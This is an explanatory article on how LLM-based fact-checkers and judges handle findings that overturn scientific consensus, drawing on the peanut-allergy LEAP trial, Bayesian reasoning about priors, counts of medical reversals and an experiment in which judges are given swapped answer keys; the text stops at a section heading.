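# How automated fact-checkers judge findings that overturn scientific consensus

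## What an automated fact-checker does with a finding that contradicts its training

An automated fact-checker uses a language model to decide whether a claim is true or supported. Some fact-checkers check single scientific claims. Others, called judges, grade answers, usually against an answer key. An AI reviewer is a language model that reviews or scores research papers. All of these systems use models that learned about science from text written before a cutoff date. Researchers occasionally publish an overturning finding, a result that, if correct, makes a widely accepted scientific claim false or obsolete. Such a finding contradicts much of the text the model learned from.

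Advice on peanuts for infants is a well-documented case. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that infants at high risk of allergy should eat no peanut before the age of three. The advice was one sentence in a policy statement about infant formula, but WBUR's *Lessons from America’s peanut allergy flip-flop* (2025) recounts how doctors, officials and parents came to apply it to every infant. In February 2015, the Learning Early About Peanut Allergy (LEAP) trial provided evidence against avoidance. Its investigators randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 11 months with severe eczema, egg allergy or both to eat peanut or avoid it until the age of five. Among the 530 with no skin reaction to peanut at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders had a peanut allergy at five, against 1.9% of the eaters. Among 98 who had already reacted to the skin test, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%. Based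 on this result, Togias, Cooper and colleagues (2017) advised in *Addendum guidelines for the prevention of peanut allergy in the United States* that high-risk infants should start on peanut as early as 4 to 6 months, with allergy testing strongly considered first.

Suppose a fact-checker runs on a model whose training text ends in 2014, and someone submits the claim that eating peanut in the first year lowers a high-risk infant's chance of peanut allergy. The claim is correct, but much of the text on infant feeding from the preceding years advises the opposite. If the system answers from memory, it may well return "false". That would be a false rejection, a verdict of false or unsupported on a correct claim. If it endorses the advice to wait until age three, that is a false acceptance, a verdict of true or supported on a claim that is wrong, retracted or superseded. If the user attaches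 the LEAP paper, the verdict is harder to predict because it depends on how the model weighs one document against what it learned in training.

### What a model learns, and up to when

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a passage. It assigns a probability to each possible word, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers, to make the actual next word more probable. After enough passages, the model completes "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest", an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026). A model's parametric knowledge is what it learned in training and can output without being given a document. The context is the text it receives with the question, such as a paper, a search result or an answer key.

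Repetition strengthens parametric knowledge because each occurrence of a statement pushes the parameters in roughly the same direction. In *LMEnt* (2025), the model recalls a fact better when more training passages mention its subject together with the answer. That model also forgets some facts as training goes on, so a result that appears only once or twice may leave little trace. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) explains the pattern as a signal against background noise. A topic's signal is stronger the more often the topic occurs, and the model's size sets the noise level, so a larger model can recall rarer facts.

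How often people wrote down a claim is a poor guide to how well they had tested it. The advice to delay introducing peanut rested only on expert opinion, as *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* points out, yet it went into guidelines and then into the advice parents received. Frequency is only one influence on a model's answers, though. Training text contains many contradictory answers to the same question, and models still tend to prefer the correct one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) examines why this happens even when the right and wrong answers are equally common.

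A knowledge cutoff is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model's release date as 1 September 2026 and its cutoff as June 2026. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the model's successor, Fable 5.2, so a newer model does not always have newer knowledge. Knowledge can also become unreliable before the training data end. For its smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the cutoff for reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the cutoff for training data. *FinCutBench* (2026), a benchmark that locates the point where a model's financial knowledge ends, also puts it at February. The gap is probably there because people keep writing about an event for years. A model whose training text ended in mid-2015 could have learned from the LEAP paper and the press reports on it, but not from the 2017 guidelines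 or anything that later cited them.

A model can also know about events after its stated cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a model that said it knew nothing about events from November 2023 onward. When its instructions included the hint that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave information about the meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on November 15, 2023.

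A training cutoff later than the reversal does not remove the difficulty, because the model has then learned from both versions. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) covers cases in which a model can give the newer fact if the prompt refers to the date, but otherwise tends to give the older one. Old advice also persists in practice for some time. Castanet's *Advice to feed babies peanuts early and often* cites surveys in which only about 29% of paediatricians and 65% of allergists reported following the expanded guidance of 2017, and some of the text from those years presumably repeats the older advice.

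### Four designs of fact-checker

The simplest fact-checker receives a claim without any documents and compares it with what it learned in training. If the finding came after the training cutoff, the system can judge only whether the claim sounds compatible with what people wrote earlier. A verdict of "false" then gives no information about the new evidence, because the system did not receive any.

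A judge with an answer key has the narrower task of deciding whether an answer agrees with a reference. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) had three language models compare parts of a machine-written explanation with the corresponding parts of an expert's. The scale ran from 0 (unrelated or contradictory meanings) to 5 (the same meaning), and a final score of at least 3 counted as a match. Such a judge does not need to know whether the expert is right. When a finding overturns the consensus and the key is out of date, even a flawless judge marks the correct new answer as wrong. If the key is up to date but the judge's parametric knowledge is old, the judge may ignore the key and mark from memory. Ghafoor and colleagues also examined the explanations that failed to match, because reasoning can differ from the expert's and still be valid, a possibility that an ordinary answer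 key does not allow for.

In the third design, the system retrieves documents and gives them to the model before the model answers. Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, distinguish two tasks that are both called claim verification. In document-guided verification, the verdict depends only on the claim and one passage. In consensus verification, the system must itself choose a set of passages from the open literature and use them to predict the field's position on the claim.

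These two tasks can have different correct answers for the same finding. The LEAP paper, taken as the single passage, supports the claim about early peanut. In the whole literature of February 2015, it is one trial against many years of contrary advice. The test set of Ai and colleagues shows how much evidence a consensus label can require. A claim about which proteins switch which genes on or off is labeled "support" only if at least five papers agree on the direction of the effect. A claim about one class of signals between cells needs at least two supporting publications. A correct result that a single laboratory published last month meets neither standard. A fact-checker that withholds support from it reports the consensus accurately but misleads any user who wants to know whether the result is true.

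In the fourth design, a language model passes a mathematical proof to a formal proof checker such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof step by step. The checker tests each step against the rules of logic, so the result does not depend on the literature or the model's memory. This works because mathematical claims are established by proof rather than physical experiment, as King (2026) notes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. No comparable checker exists for claims about peanuts.

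Outside formal proof, the designs differ in where the old view can enter. Fouilhé and colleagues cite a classification from earlier work that distinguishes three kinds of conflict. An intra-memory conflict lies within the model's parametric knowledge and shows up when differently phrased questions get different answers. A fact-checker that works from memory is exposed to this kind. A context-memory conflict is between the context and the parametric knowledge, as when a judge with old knowledge receives a new answer key. An inter-context conflict is between documents, and a system that retrieves both the LEAP paper and the advice from 2000 has to resolve this kind.

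No fixed rule settles every context-memory conflict, in which a prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Fouilhé and colleagues use the example of the statement that Argentina are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final. A model that learned the old fact should accept the new result when it appears in the prompt. But a model that readily defers to its prompt can also be misled by any false statement someone puts there. A fact-checker for science has to accept the LEAP paper and reject a fabricated trial with equally striking numbers, even though both contradict its training text.

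### Supported, refuted, not enough information

Most scientific fact-checkers choose among three labels, which Ghafoor and colleagues call Correct, Incorrect and Not Enough Information. Other researchers call the first two "supported" and "refuted". The third label is an abstention, and it is usually the right answer when a system that relies only on what it learned in training checks a finding from after its training cutoff.

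The boundary between "refuted" and "not enough information" differs between studies. Ai and colleagues return "refute" when the evidence contradicts the claim or when a thorough search finds nothing to substantiate it. They reserve "uncertain" for cases where relevant evidence exists but is ambiguous, incomplete or conflicting. As in a significance test, they don't accept a claim until evidence establishes it. They state that "refute" means there is no warrant to accept the claim, not that the claim is false.

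Labeling a claim "refuted" when a search finds no support for it is sensible for a curator deciding whether an entry belongs in a database, but it causes trouble with new findings. A result from last week has hardly any supporting documents besides its own paper. If the search misses that paper, the system gives the result the same label as a claim disproved many times over, and a reader who sees "refuted" will think somebody has tested the claim and found it wrong.

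Merging the labels also distorts the measurement. If a study counts every verdict other than "supported" as a rejection, it counts justified abstentions as errors. If it allows only "true" and "false", the fact-checker has to guess when it would otherwise abstain. Leaving abstentions out of the count can hide a large difference in how a system treats familiar and overturning findings. A system that answered "supported" to every familiar finding and "not enough information" to every overturning one would have no false rejections. Studies therefore need to report the share of abstentions separately.

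### Three kinds of change

Accepted claims change in several ways, which cause different problems for a fact-checker. One way is that a new result contradicts the accepted view, as the LEAP trial did. The standard advice had been to keep peanut away from infants at high risk of peanut allergy, but the trial provided strong evidence that avoidance raised their risk. In such cases, a fact-checker that relies on older text will typically err by rejecting a true claim.

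A retraction, by contrast, removes support for a paper's claim without showing that the opposite is true. Something similar happened with peanut advice. *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines* notes that in 2008 the American Academy of Pediatrics reported no convincing evidence for delaying peanut, and offered no further guidance. From then until 2015, a careful fact-checker would have answered "not enough information" to the claim that delay prevents allergy. An automated one may keep answering "supported", because the original statements and everything that repeated them are still in its training text, while the withdrawal may be a short notice that few people ever quoted. The typical error here is false acceptance of the old claim, which is also a risk when later work disproves a published result. The test set of Ai and colleagues contains such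 disproved claims, including planets that astronomers announced and later found to be false positives.

The third kind is a revision, which changes the strength or scope of advice but keeps part of it. Togias and colleagues use "recommends" for strong advice and "suggests" for weak advice. They define scope by dividing infants into three groups: those with severe eczema or egg allergy, those with milder eczema, and those with neither. The scope later changed. Castanet reports that a 2021 update called for introducing peanut and other major allergens between four and six months without prior screening. *Real-World LEAP Implementation* describes how countries that all adopted early peanut introduction still disagreed about the starting age and about whether the advice was for high-risk infants or for everyone. A fact-checker therefore can't judge a claim such as "infants need an allergy test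 before their first peanut" until someone specifies which infants, where and when.

Medical advice on beta-blockers is now being revised. These drugs lower blood pressure, and doctors have commonly prescribed them after heart attacks for more than 40 years, often for life. Howard (2026), in *After a heart attack, beta-blockers are often a lifelong medicine*, reports that a 2023 US guideline stopped recommending long-term use for patients with chronic coronary disease who had not had a heart attack in the past year. *Effect of beta blockers in acute and chronic coronary syndromes* (2026) reports that other guidelines still recommended the drugs after a heart attack however well the heart pumps, although recent trials have cast doubt on the benefit for patients whose pumping function is preserved. A fact-checker that passes the sentence "heart-attack patients should take beta-blockers for life"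 has accepted a claim that is too broad for the newer evidence. This is another false acceptance, and it is harder to notice than one involving a retraction because the old sentence may still be right for some patients. A system can also make the opposite error and declare the drugs useless after a heart attack, which the trials do not show.

### The question

A bare count of rejected discoveries would not show that fact-checkers are biased against them. Overturning findings tend to be recent, to rest on few papers and to come from after the cutoff, and any of these could produce a rejection even if the contradiction with the accepted view played no part. The comparison has to hold the evidence fixed: is a correct overturning finding rejected more often than an equally well-supported finding that fits the accepted view? In symbols, with *E* for the strength of the evidence, the quantity of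 interest is

P(rejected | correct, overturns the accepted view, *E*) − P(rejected | correct, fits the accepted view, *E*).

A positive difference means that the fact-checker penalises correct reversals. For LEAP, a fair comparison would be another randomised trial from the same year, of similar size and quality, with an equally clear but unsurprising result. Evidence that the findings are correct must come from outside the fact-checker, such as from later trials or a verified proof.

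Some penalty on reversals may be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, equally strong evidence leaves a claim that was improbable beforehand less probable than one that was already likely, and a fact-checker that ignored this would accept many surprising results that are wrong. The rate of false acceptance should be reported alongside the difference above, because a system that approved every paper would show no penalty on reversals but be useless as a fact-checker.

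## When rejecting a surprising finding is a mistake

Bayes' rule also gives the size of the penalty that a surprising finding deserves. The rule is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is the same as odds of 1 to 19. The prior is the probability a fact-checker gives the claim before it considers the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying prior odds by likelihood ratio gives the new odds:

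odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A claim that contradicts the accepted view might have a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The claim is then almost seven times as probable as before but still more likely false than true, so a fact-checker is right not to endorse it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 100 would instead raise the odds to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84%.

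Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, arrives at the same figures for early Alzheimer's research, assuming a prior of 5%, which may be generous. If a reader knows only that a result was statistically significant, the likelihood ratio is the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) divided by its false-positive rate. With 50% power, a false-positive rate of 5% gives a ratio of 10, and a rate of 0.5% gives 100. At the usual 5% rate, the ratio cannot exceed 20 however many subjects the study has, so one significant result cannot raise a claim with a 5% prior above 51%.

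That ceiling does not apply when the reader can use the actual data. If the 530 infants in the LEAP trial who had no skin reaction were split about evenly between eating and avoiding peanuts, the observed numbers of allergies are over a million times more probable under the two rates the trial found than under a single shared rate. Chance is then a negligible worry, but a biased design, an error in the data or fraud can also make a trial's result misleading. If a false claim would still have a 1% chance of producing such a report in one of those ways, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100.

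A fact-checker is therefore right to doubt surprising claims, but its doubt becomes an error when the probabilities it gives are lower than the share of those claims that turn out to be true. The match between the two is called calibration. If a fact-checker gives each of a large group of claims a 34% probability, its scepticism is justified if about a third prove correct, but far too strong if 84% do.

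### Counting the consensus twice

Suppose a fact-checker gives a claim a 5% prior, then reads a trial with a likelihood ratio of 100 in the claim's favour. Because the result conflicts with the accepted view, the fact-checker treats the trial as less reliable and marks the ratio down to 10. It then gives the claim a probability of 34% instead of 84%, and calls it probably false when it should have called it probably true. The fact-checker has counted the consensus against the claim twice, first in the prior and then in its reading of the evidence. This has the same effect as starting from a prior of about 0.5% (odds of 1 to 190) and keeping the trial's ratio at 100.

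This mistake is easy to make because a surprising result is a reason to suspect an error, but Bayes' rule already includes that suspicion. In the correct calculation, the claim still has a 16% chance of being false after the trial. If the claim had started at even odds, the same trial would have left only a 1% chance. The consensus accounts for the whole difference, so a fact-checker that also discounts the trial for being surprising counts the consensus twice. Faults in the study itself, such as a small sample or a missing control group, are valid reasons to lower the likelihood ratio, as long as the fact-checker would lower it equally for a study with the same fault and an expected result.

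Historians and philosophers of science have described something close to double counting in people. Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" for the set of assumptions and standard practices within which scientists in a field work. *Challenging dominant physics paradigms* (Campanario and Martin, 2004) summarises his view that when an experiment contradicts the theory, scientists may keep the theory and reject the experiment as untrustworthy. It adds that scientists in effect prefer, without question, the evidence that established the paradigm to any new evidence against it. Korbinian Brodmann's 1909 map of the brain, which divides it by cell structure and is still in use, seems to have met with this treatment. *The psychology of experimental psychologists* recounts that for decades critics who could not see his fine distinctions faulted the evidence, calling the work poorly reproducible and lacking in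 objectivity.

Further studies correct the error, but slowly. The likelihood ratios of independent studies multiply, so two studies with a ratio of 100 each give 10,000 and raise the claim's probability from 5% to over 99%. A fact-checker that marks each ratio down to 10 gets a product of 100 and reaches only 84% after two studies, which it should have reached after one. If it marks every contrary study down to a ratio of 1, no number of studies will change its estimate.

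The prior can also count the same evidence twice. Multiplying the ratios is exact only if the studies are independent, and Pollanen notes that shared methods or populations weaken the combined evidence. Papers that only cite the same source add even less. Tatsioni (2007) examined articles citing two large observational studies from 1993 that had proposed major benefits of vitamin E for the heart. Researchers kept defending those benefits after large randomised trials had contradicted them. For a language model trained on this literature, each defence is more text in favour of vitamin E, even though all of them may go back to the same two studies. The advice to delay introducing peanut to children became widespread in a similar way. A fact-checker whose prior depends on the number of such statements starts with too low a probability for the new finding.

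### Why accuracy hides the fault

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is a poor measure here because it can be high even when a fact-checker misses every correct claim. If a test has 1,000 claims that overturn the consensus and 50 of them are correct, a fact-checker that rejects all 1,000 is right 950 times, which is an accuracy of 95%.

Suppose a second fact-checker accepts 40 of the 50 correct claims and mistakenly accepts 60 of the 950 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 93%, two points lower than the first's, but it has found four-fifths of the real discoveries, and 40 of the 100 claims it accepts are correct. A fact-checker's failure to accept correct reversals is even harder to see in a general test. If the 50 correct reversals are among 10,000 claims of every kind, rejecting all 50 lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point.

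Calibration can mislead too if a study looks only at the average. A fact-checker that gives each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 5% is perfectly calibrated, since 5% of them are true, but it treats a claim backed by a large trial the same as a rumour. A study therefore has to check calibration within groups of claims whose evidence is about equally strong. Separate error rates for correct and wrong claims distinguish the first two fact-checkers. The first rejects all of the correct claims and accepts none of the wrong ones, while the second rejects 20% of the correct claims and accepts about 6% of the wrong ones.

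### The matched comparison

Holding the evidence fixed means pairing each correct finding that overturns the consensus with an equally well-supported one that fits it. A medical study of how well influential results hold up offers a model. In *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, Ioannidis (2005) paired each of 49 highly cited articles with a less cited one from the same journal and year and with the same design, randomised or not. He searched each journal in order from 1 July, so that the paired articles had had about the same time to gather citations, and then used a form of regression that accounts for the pairing.

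A test of fact-checkers could copy this procedure and also match studies on sample size and the precision of the result. The journal matters because a fact-checker may trust a famous one. The closest match is between a study and a copy of it with the same methods but the direction of the result reversed. The fact-checker would grade the methods in both versions, and a lower grade for the version with the unwelcome result would be direct evidence of double counting.

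The table gives the probabilities that a perfect fact-checker would reach, starting from a prior of 50% for the conforming finding and 5% for the overturning one. The last column instead gives the results for a fact-checker that divides the likelihood ratio of an overturning finding by ten.

| Likelihood ratio of the evidence | Conforming finding | Overturning finding, read correctly | Overturning finding, evidence marked down |
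|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 34% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 84% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 98% | 84% |

If a fact-checker answers "true" when its probability is above 50% and "false" when it is below, the faulty one and the sound one give the same verdict in the top and bottom rows and differ only in the middle. A test built from weak studies, or from reversals that overwhelming evidence has settled, could therefore miss a tenfold bias completely. Recording probabilities instead of verdicts solves much of this problem, since the two fact-checkers' probabilities differ in every row.

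The top row also shows how a careless comparison can make a sound fact-checker look biased. When the likelihood ratio is 10, a sound fact-checker accepts the conforming finding and rejects the overturning one. Some of the overturning findings it rejects will turn out to be correct, and those rejections look like prejudice in hindsight, even though they were the best verdicts given the evidence available.

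The cut-off can also differ from 50%. If accepting a wrong claim does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the sensible cut-off is 90%, and a fact-checker should not rate a finding "true" if it is 84% likely to be correct. The fact-checker should apply the same cut-off to findings that fit the consensus.

### How often accepted findings fall

The prior of 5% was an assumption, and the verdict can depend on it. Medicine offers the best counts of how often an accepted view fails. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) counts medical reversals, which it defines as practices that randomised trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. The researchers found 3,017 randomised trials of a medical practice in *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and in *The New England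 Journal of Medicine* from 2011 to 2017. Of these, 1,644 tested an established practice rather than a new one, and 415 of those had a negative result. The researchers dropped 19 of the 415 because a systematic review contradicted them, which left 396 reversals.

The 396 reversals make up 13% of all the trials and, more usefully, 24% of the trials that tested an established practice. One reversal concerned compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots in the legs after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were as common with thigh-length stockings as without, and skin problems and other adverse events were more common with them. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Counting only the confirmed reversals would lower the 24% to about 13%.

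The share is lower in cancer medicine. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers leading oncology journals from 2009 to 2018 and lists 64 reversals, about 13% of the 495 trials of established practices. No meta-analysis had yet pooled the evidence for 41 of the candidate reversals.

Ioannidis examined influential findings instead of practices. He compared original clinical studies from 1990 to 2003 that had more than 1,000 citations each with later research that was larger, similar in size or better controlled. Forty-five of the studies claimed that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 7 of them, found much weaker or more limited effects for another 7, and replicated 20. The remaining 11 went largely unchallenged. Of the 34 that had been put to a comparable test, about a fifth were contradicted and about two-fifths were either contradicted or weakened.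 Later research contradicted or weakened 5 of the 6 studies without randomisation, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials. A fact-checker that gives all highly cited findings the same high prior does not account for this difference.

If the prior is 24% instead of 5%, a likelihood ratio of 10 raises the probability that an overturning claim is correct to 76%. With a prior of 13%, the probability rises to about 60%. Evidence that was too weak to support the claim at a prior of 5% is therefore strong enough at either of these priors. In this part of medicine, a fact-checker that gives every challenge to an established practice a 5% prior will reject correct findings even if it interprets each trial perfectly.

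These shares are still rough guides. Researchers tend to run trials of practices that somebody already doubts, and editors of leading journals may favour results that upset common practice. Both would make the share too high for accepted practices in general. A trial can also miss a real benefit. And most of these reversals show only that something works less well than doctors thought, which is a more modest claim than a new theory of gravity. A different kind of record comes from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and has changed the conclusions of some when updating them.

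Outside medicine the prior can be much lower, so no single level of scepticism suits every field. Ashouri, Hajikhani and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* that discoveries that redirect a field are by nature rare and extreme. In their data on US patents, an invention had to rank high on impact, novelty and break with the past all at once to count as one. Pollanen gives illustrative priors of about 30% for clinical trials that follow promising earlier trials, 5 to 15% for exploratory social psychology and 1 in 100,000 for a scan of the whole genome.

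### The case for deference, and the reply

The simplest argument for siding with the consensus is that most challenges to it are wrong. *The Anna Karenina principle* (2011) adds a practical reason: science has to be conservative because otherwise it would constantly turn to new paradigms. If 50 of 1,000 challenges are correct, a field that took up all of them would be wrong 19 times for every time it was right. Kuhn held that some dogmatism in scientific training and practice is useful as long as the paradigm is not in crisis. The chemist Michael Polanyi went further and argued that scientific method needs an orthodoxy that permits only limited dissent. Campanario and Martin, who report both views, also see an advantage, because researchers who take sound basic principles for granted reach the open questions sooner.

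They also point out that attention is limited, and a busy scientist who spends days on an outsider's theory has less time for other work. This argument applies less to an automated fact-checker, which can read one more paper with little extra time or compute.

Deference to scientific consensus has sometimes gone wrong. In 1961 the sociologist Bernard Barber pointed out that scientists resist discoveries even though open-mindedness is among their strongest norms. Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, follows up on this with accounts by Nobel laureates. Nineteen met resistance from other scientists, and 24 had trouble with editors or referees over work that later earned them the prize. One referee of the paper on superfluid helium-3 argued that the system could not behave as the paper suggested, a judgement based on prior belief. Other rejections had little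 to do with consensus. *Nature* turned away Hans Krebs's first report on the citric acid cycle because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks.

These accounts show that scientists have wrongly rejected important discoveries, but not how often. Campanario began with Nobel prizes, so every finding in the collection is a success. The referees who were wrong about helium-3 may have been right to reject many other impossible-sounding results, but nobody collects those correct rejections. Judging the referees would also require the rejected papers that were wrong. *Scientific novelty beyond the experiment* acknowledges that conservatism in peer review can keep errors out but can also hold up legitimate progress.

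In terms of Bayes' rule, the two camps disagree less than it seems. The argument that most challenges fail justifies a low prior, but it doesn't justify reading a strong trial as a weak one. Barber's norm of open-mindedness requires that the evidence count in full, but it allows a new theory to start at less than even odds. The response to cold fusion combined a low prior with open-mindedness. Physicists had good grounds to doubt the claim, but, as Campanario and Martin note, scientists openly considered and tested it, and rejected it when the evidence did not support it.

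Strong enough evidence can overcome a very low prior. Candidate-gene studies picked a few genes in advance and looked for links to a disease. On Pollanen's illustrative figures, they had a prior of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 10, so only 17% of their positive results were true and it was correct to doubt them. Genome-wide studies then replaced them. Their priors were far lower, at 1 in 100,000, but their threshold was so strict that a positive result had a likelihood ratio of about 16 million, and 99% of such results would be true. Pollanen regards a jump of this size as a measurable sign of what Kuhn called a paradigm shift. A fact-checker that learned its scepticism from candidate-gene studies and applied it to genome-wide results would reject findings that are almost certainly correct.

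Kuhn's defence of dogmatism also depends on somebody keeping a record of results that don't fit, because in his account they accumulate until the paradigm enters a crisis. A fact-checker that judges each paper separately and then starts afresh keeps no such record. Suppose two independent studies support the same claim against the consensus, each with a likelihood ratio of 10. If the claim's prior probability is 5%, either study alone raises it to 34%, so the fact-checker rejects the claim twice, each time correctly given the evidence it had. Together, the studies raise the probability to 84%.

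Human science has partly solved this problem by publishing results that nobody can yet explain. *The Anna Karenina principle* recounts that when researchers reported magnetic stripes on the ocean floor in 1958 and 1961, neither they nor their colleagues knew quite what to make of them. The data stayed in the journals, and the stripes later became evidence that the sea floor spreads and the continents move, an idea that had met overwhelmingly critical reactions when Alfred Wegener proposed it in a 1915 book.

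## Experiments in which the answer key contradicts the judge's memory

Researchers can rarely reverse a study's result without changing the rest of the study. An answer key is easier to reverse because it is often a single word. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 language models act as judges and replaced the correct keys with false ones. Most of the models became much less accurate, although a judge that grades by the key, as instructed, should be just as accurate after the replacement.

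*Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had earlier reported a more reassuring result. It found that models that had answered a question wrongly could still grade answers to it accurately once they had the reference answer. In that study the reference answer corrected the model's mistake, whereas Lee and colleagues studied cases in which the model has the right answer and the reference answer is wrong.

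### One question, two keys, two answers

Each item starts with a question and its original key. The researchers created a swapped key by replacing the original with a wrong answer. For each key, they had GPT-4o write a one-sentence answer that agreed with it. A judge receives one key and one answer at a time, so each question gives four pairings. The judge must reply "correct" if the answer agrees with the key it received and "incorrect" if it doesn't, regardless of the facts.

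In one item, the answer is the word that completes "Iceland is made up of a series of". The original key is "volcanoes" and the swapped key is "glaciers". The table compares the required verdicts with those of two imaginary judges, one that marks from memory and one that rejects every answer when the key looks wrong.

| Key | Answer | Required verdict | Marks from memory | Rejects everything if the key looks wrong |
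|---|---|---|---|---|
| volcanoes | volcanoes | correct | correct | correct |
| volcanoes | glaciers | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| glaciers | volcanoes | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| glaciers | glaciers | correct | incorrect | incorrect |

Lee and colleagues measure the fault with an accuracy gap:

accuracy gap = accuracy with original keys − accuracy with swapped keys

A judge that follows the key gets all four rows right and has a gap of zero. A judge that marks from memory gets the first two rows right and the last two wrong, so its gap is 100 points. A judge that rejects everything happens to be right in the third row, so its gap is 50 points.

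The last two rows correspond to the two errors a fact-checker can make about a reversal. Suppose "glaciers" were a new finding and "volcanoes" the view it replaced. Passing "volcanoes" in the third row would be a false acceptance, and failing "glaciers" in the fourth would be a false rejection.

The questions came from four existing datasets. About 1,000 each came from NQ-Open (general knowledge), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and SciQ (school science), and 452 came from FreshQA, which labels each question by how quickly its answer changes. The researchers swapped keys in two main ways. A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same dataset, so the key for a question about the number of University of California campuses changed from "10" to "126". A plausible swap used a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5, as in the Iceland item. The researchers kept only swapped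 keys that all 13 judges had identified as wrong.

### Thirteen judges on four datasets

The judges were three GPT models from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. The next table gives their results on SciQ with random swaps, with the error rates for swapped keys in the last two columns. In the model names, the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters, and "think" marks a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

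| Judge | Accuracy, original keys | Accuracy, swapped keys | Gap (points) | Rejects the answer that matches the key | Accepts the original answer against the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 48.7 | 86% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.8% | 56.7% | 41.1 | 68% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 2.3 | 1% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2% | 44.2% | 48.0 | 60% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.6% | 56.5% | 41.1 | 74% | 13% |
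| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 59.8 | 70% | 58% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5% | 57.2% | 42.3 | 82% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95.0% | 45.7% | 49.3 | 77% | 32% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% | 57.6 | 53% | 77% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 44.3 | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 49.3 | 85% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-4B-think | 98.3% | 58.3% | 40.0 | 7% | 76% |
| Qwen-3-30B-think | 99.0% | 85.2% | 13.8 | 6% | 25% |

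GPT-4o scored 49.8% because it rejected most answers, not because it guessed at random. With a swapped key, it rejected 86% of the answers that matched the key and about 85% of the original answers, much like the imaginary judge that rejects everything when the key looks wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to marking from memory, since it accepted 77% of the original answers even though they contradicted the key. Qwen-3-4B-think instead accepted most answers of both kinds.

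These differences matter for reversals because judges with similar gaps can make opposite errors. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-4B-think have gaps of 41 and 40 points. If the swapped keys were new findings, GPT-4.1 would mostly fail people who gave the new answer, while Qwen-3-4B-think would mostly pass people who gave the old one.

The gaps were largest on SciQ. With random swaps, the median gap of the 13 judges was 44 points on SciQ, 27 on NQ-Open, 24 on FreshQA and 13 on PopQA. With plausible swaps, the median was 15 points on SciQ and less than 4 on each of the other datasets. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the fault doesn't show up on PopQA because a "who" question still makes sense when one name replaces another. SciQ, by contrast, tests precise facts that have long been stable and that the models have learned well.

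### Evidence that memory is the cause

FreshQA allowed a more direct check because it separates questions whose answers never change, change slowly or change fast. The gap was largest for answers that never change and low for fast-changing ones, which the judges presumably know less firmly. This pattern is worrying for science because findings that overturn consensus contradict long-settled views.

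In another test, the researchers swapped in the names of people whose Wikipedia pages had very many or very few views. In one item, the answer key gave Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, and in another it gave the obscure Jeong Ji-u as the father of Ramkarpal Singh. Famous names produced larger gaps for every judge. A model has learned a lot about Dwayne Johnson, including many films he did appear in, so it has more grounds for rejecting the key.

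Lee and colleagues then took questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the original key and used the judge's answer as the swapped key. This almost eliminated the gap on NQ-Open. They conclude that the judges can follow the grading procedure and depart from it only when the key contradicts what they have learned.

The result doesn't fit that explanation as well as it first seems to. On these questions, the original key contradicted the judge's answer. A judge that always sided with its memory would have done worse with the original keys than with the swapped ones, but the two accuracies were nearly equal. The judges therefore seem to have followed true keys that corrected their mistakes, as in *Reference-Guided Verdict*. They may have held these answers weakly, or recognised the right answer when they saw it. Some of the disagreements were also slight. For the separation of church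 and state, the original key was "separationism" and GPT-4o's answer was "secularism". A judge can accept some corrections to its memory, and the large gaps in accuracy come from contradictions of facts it knows well.

### Instructions and step-by-step reasoning

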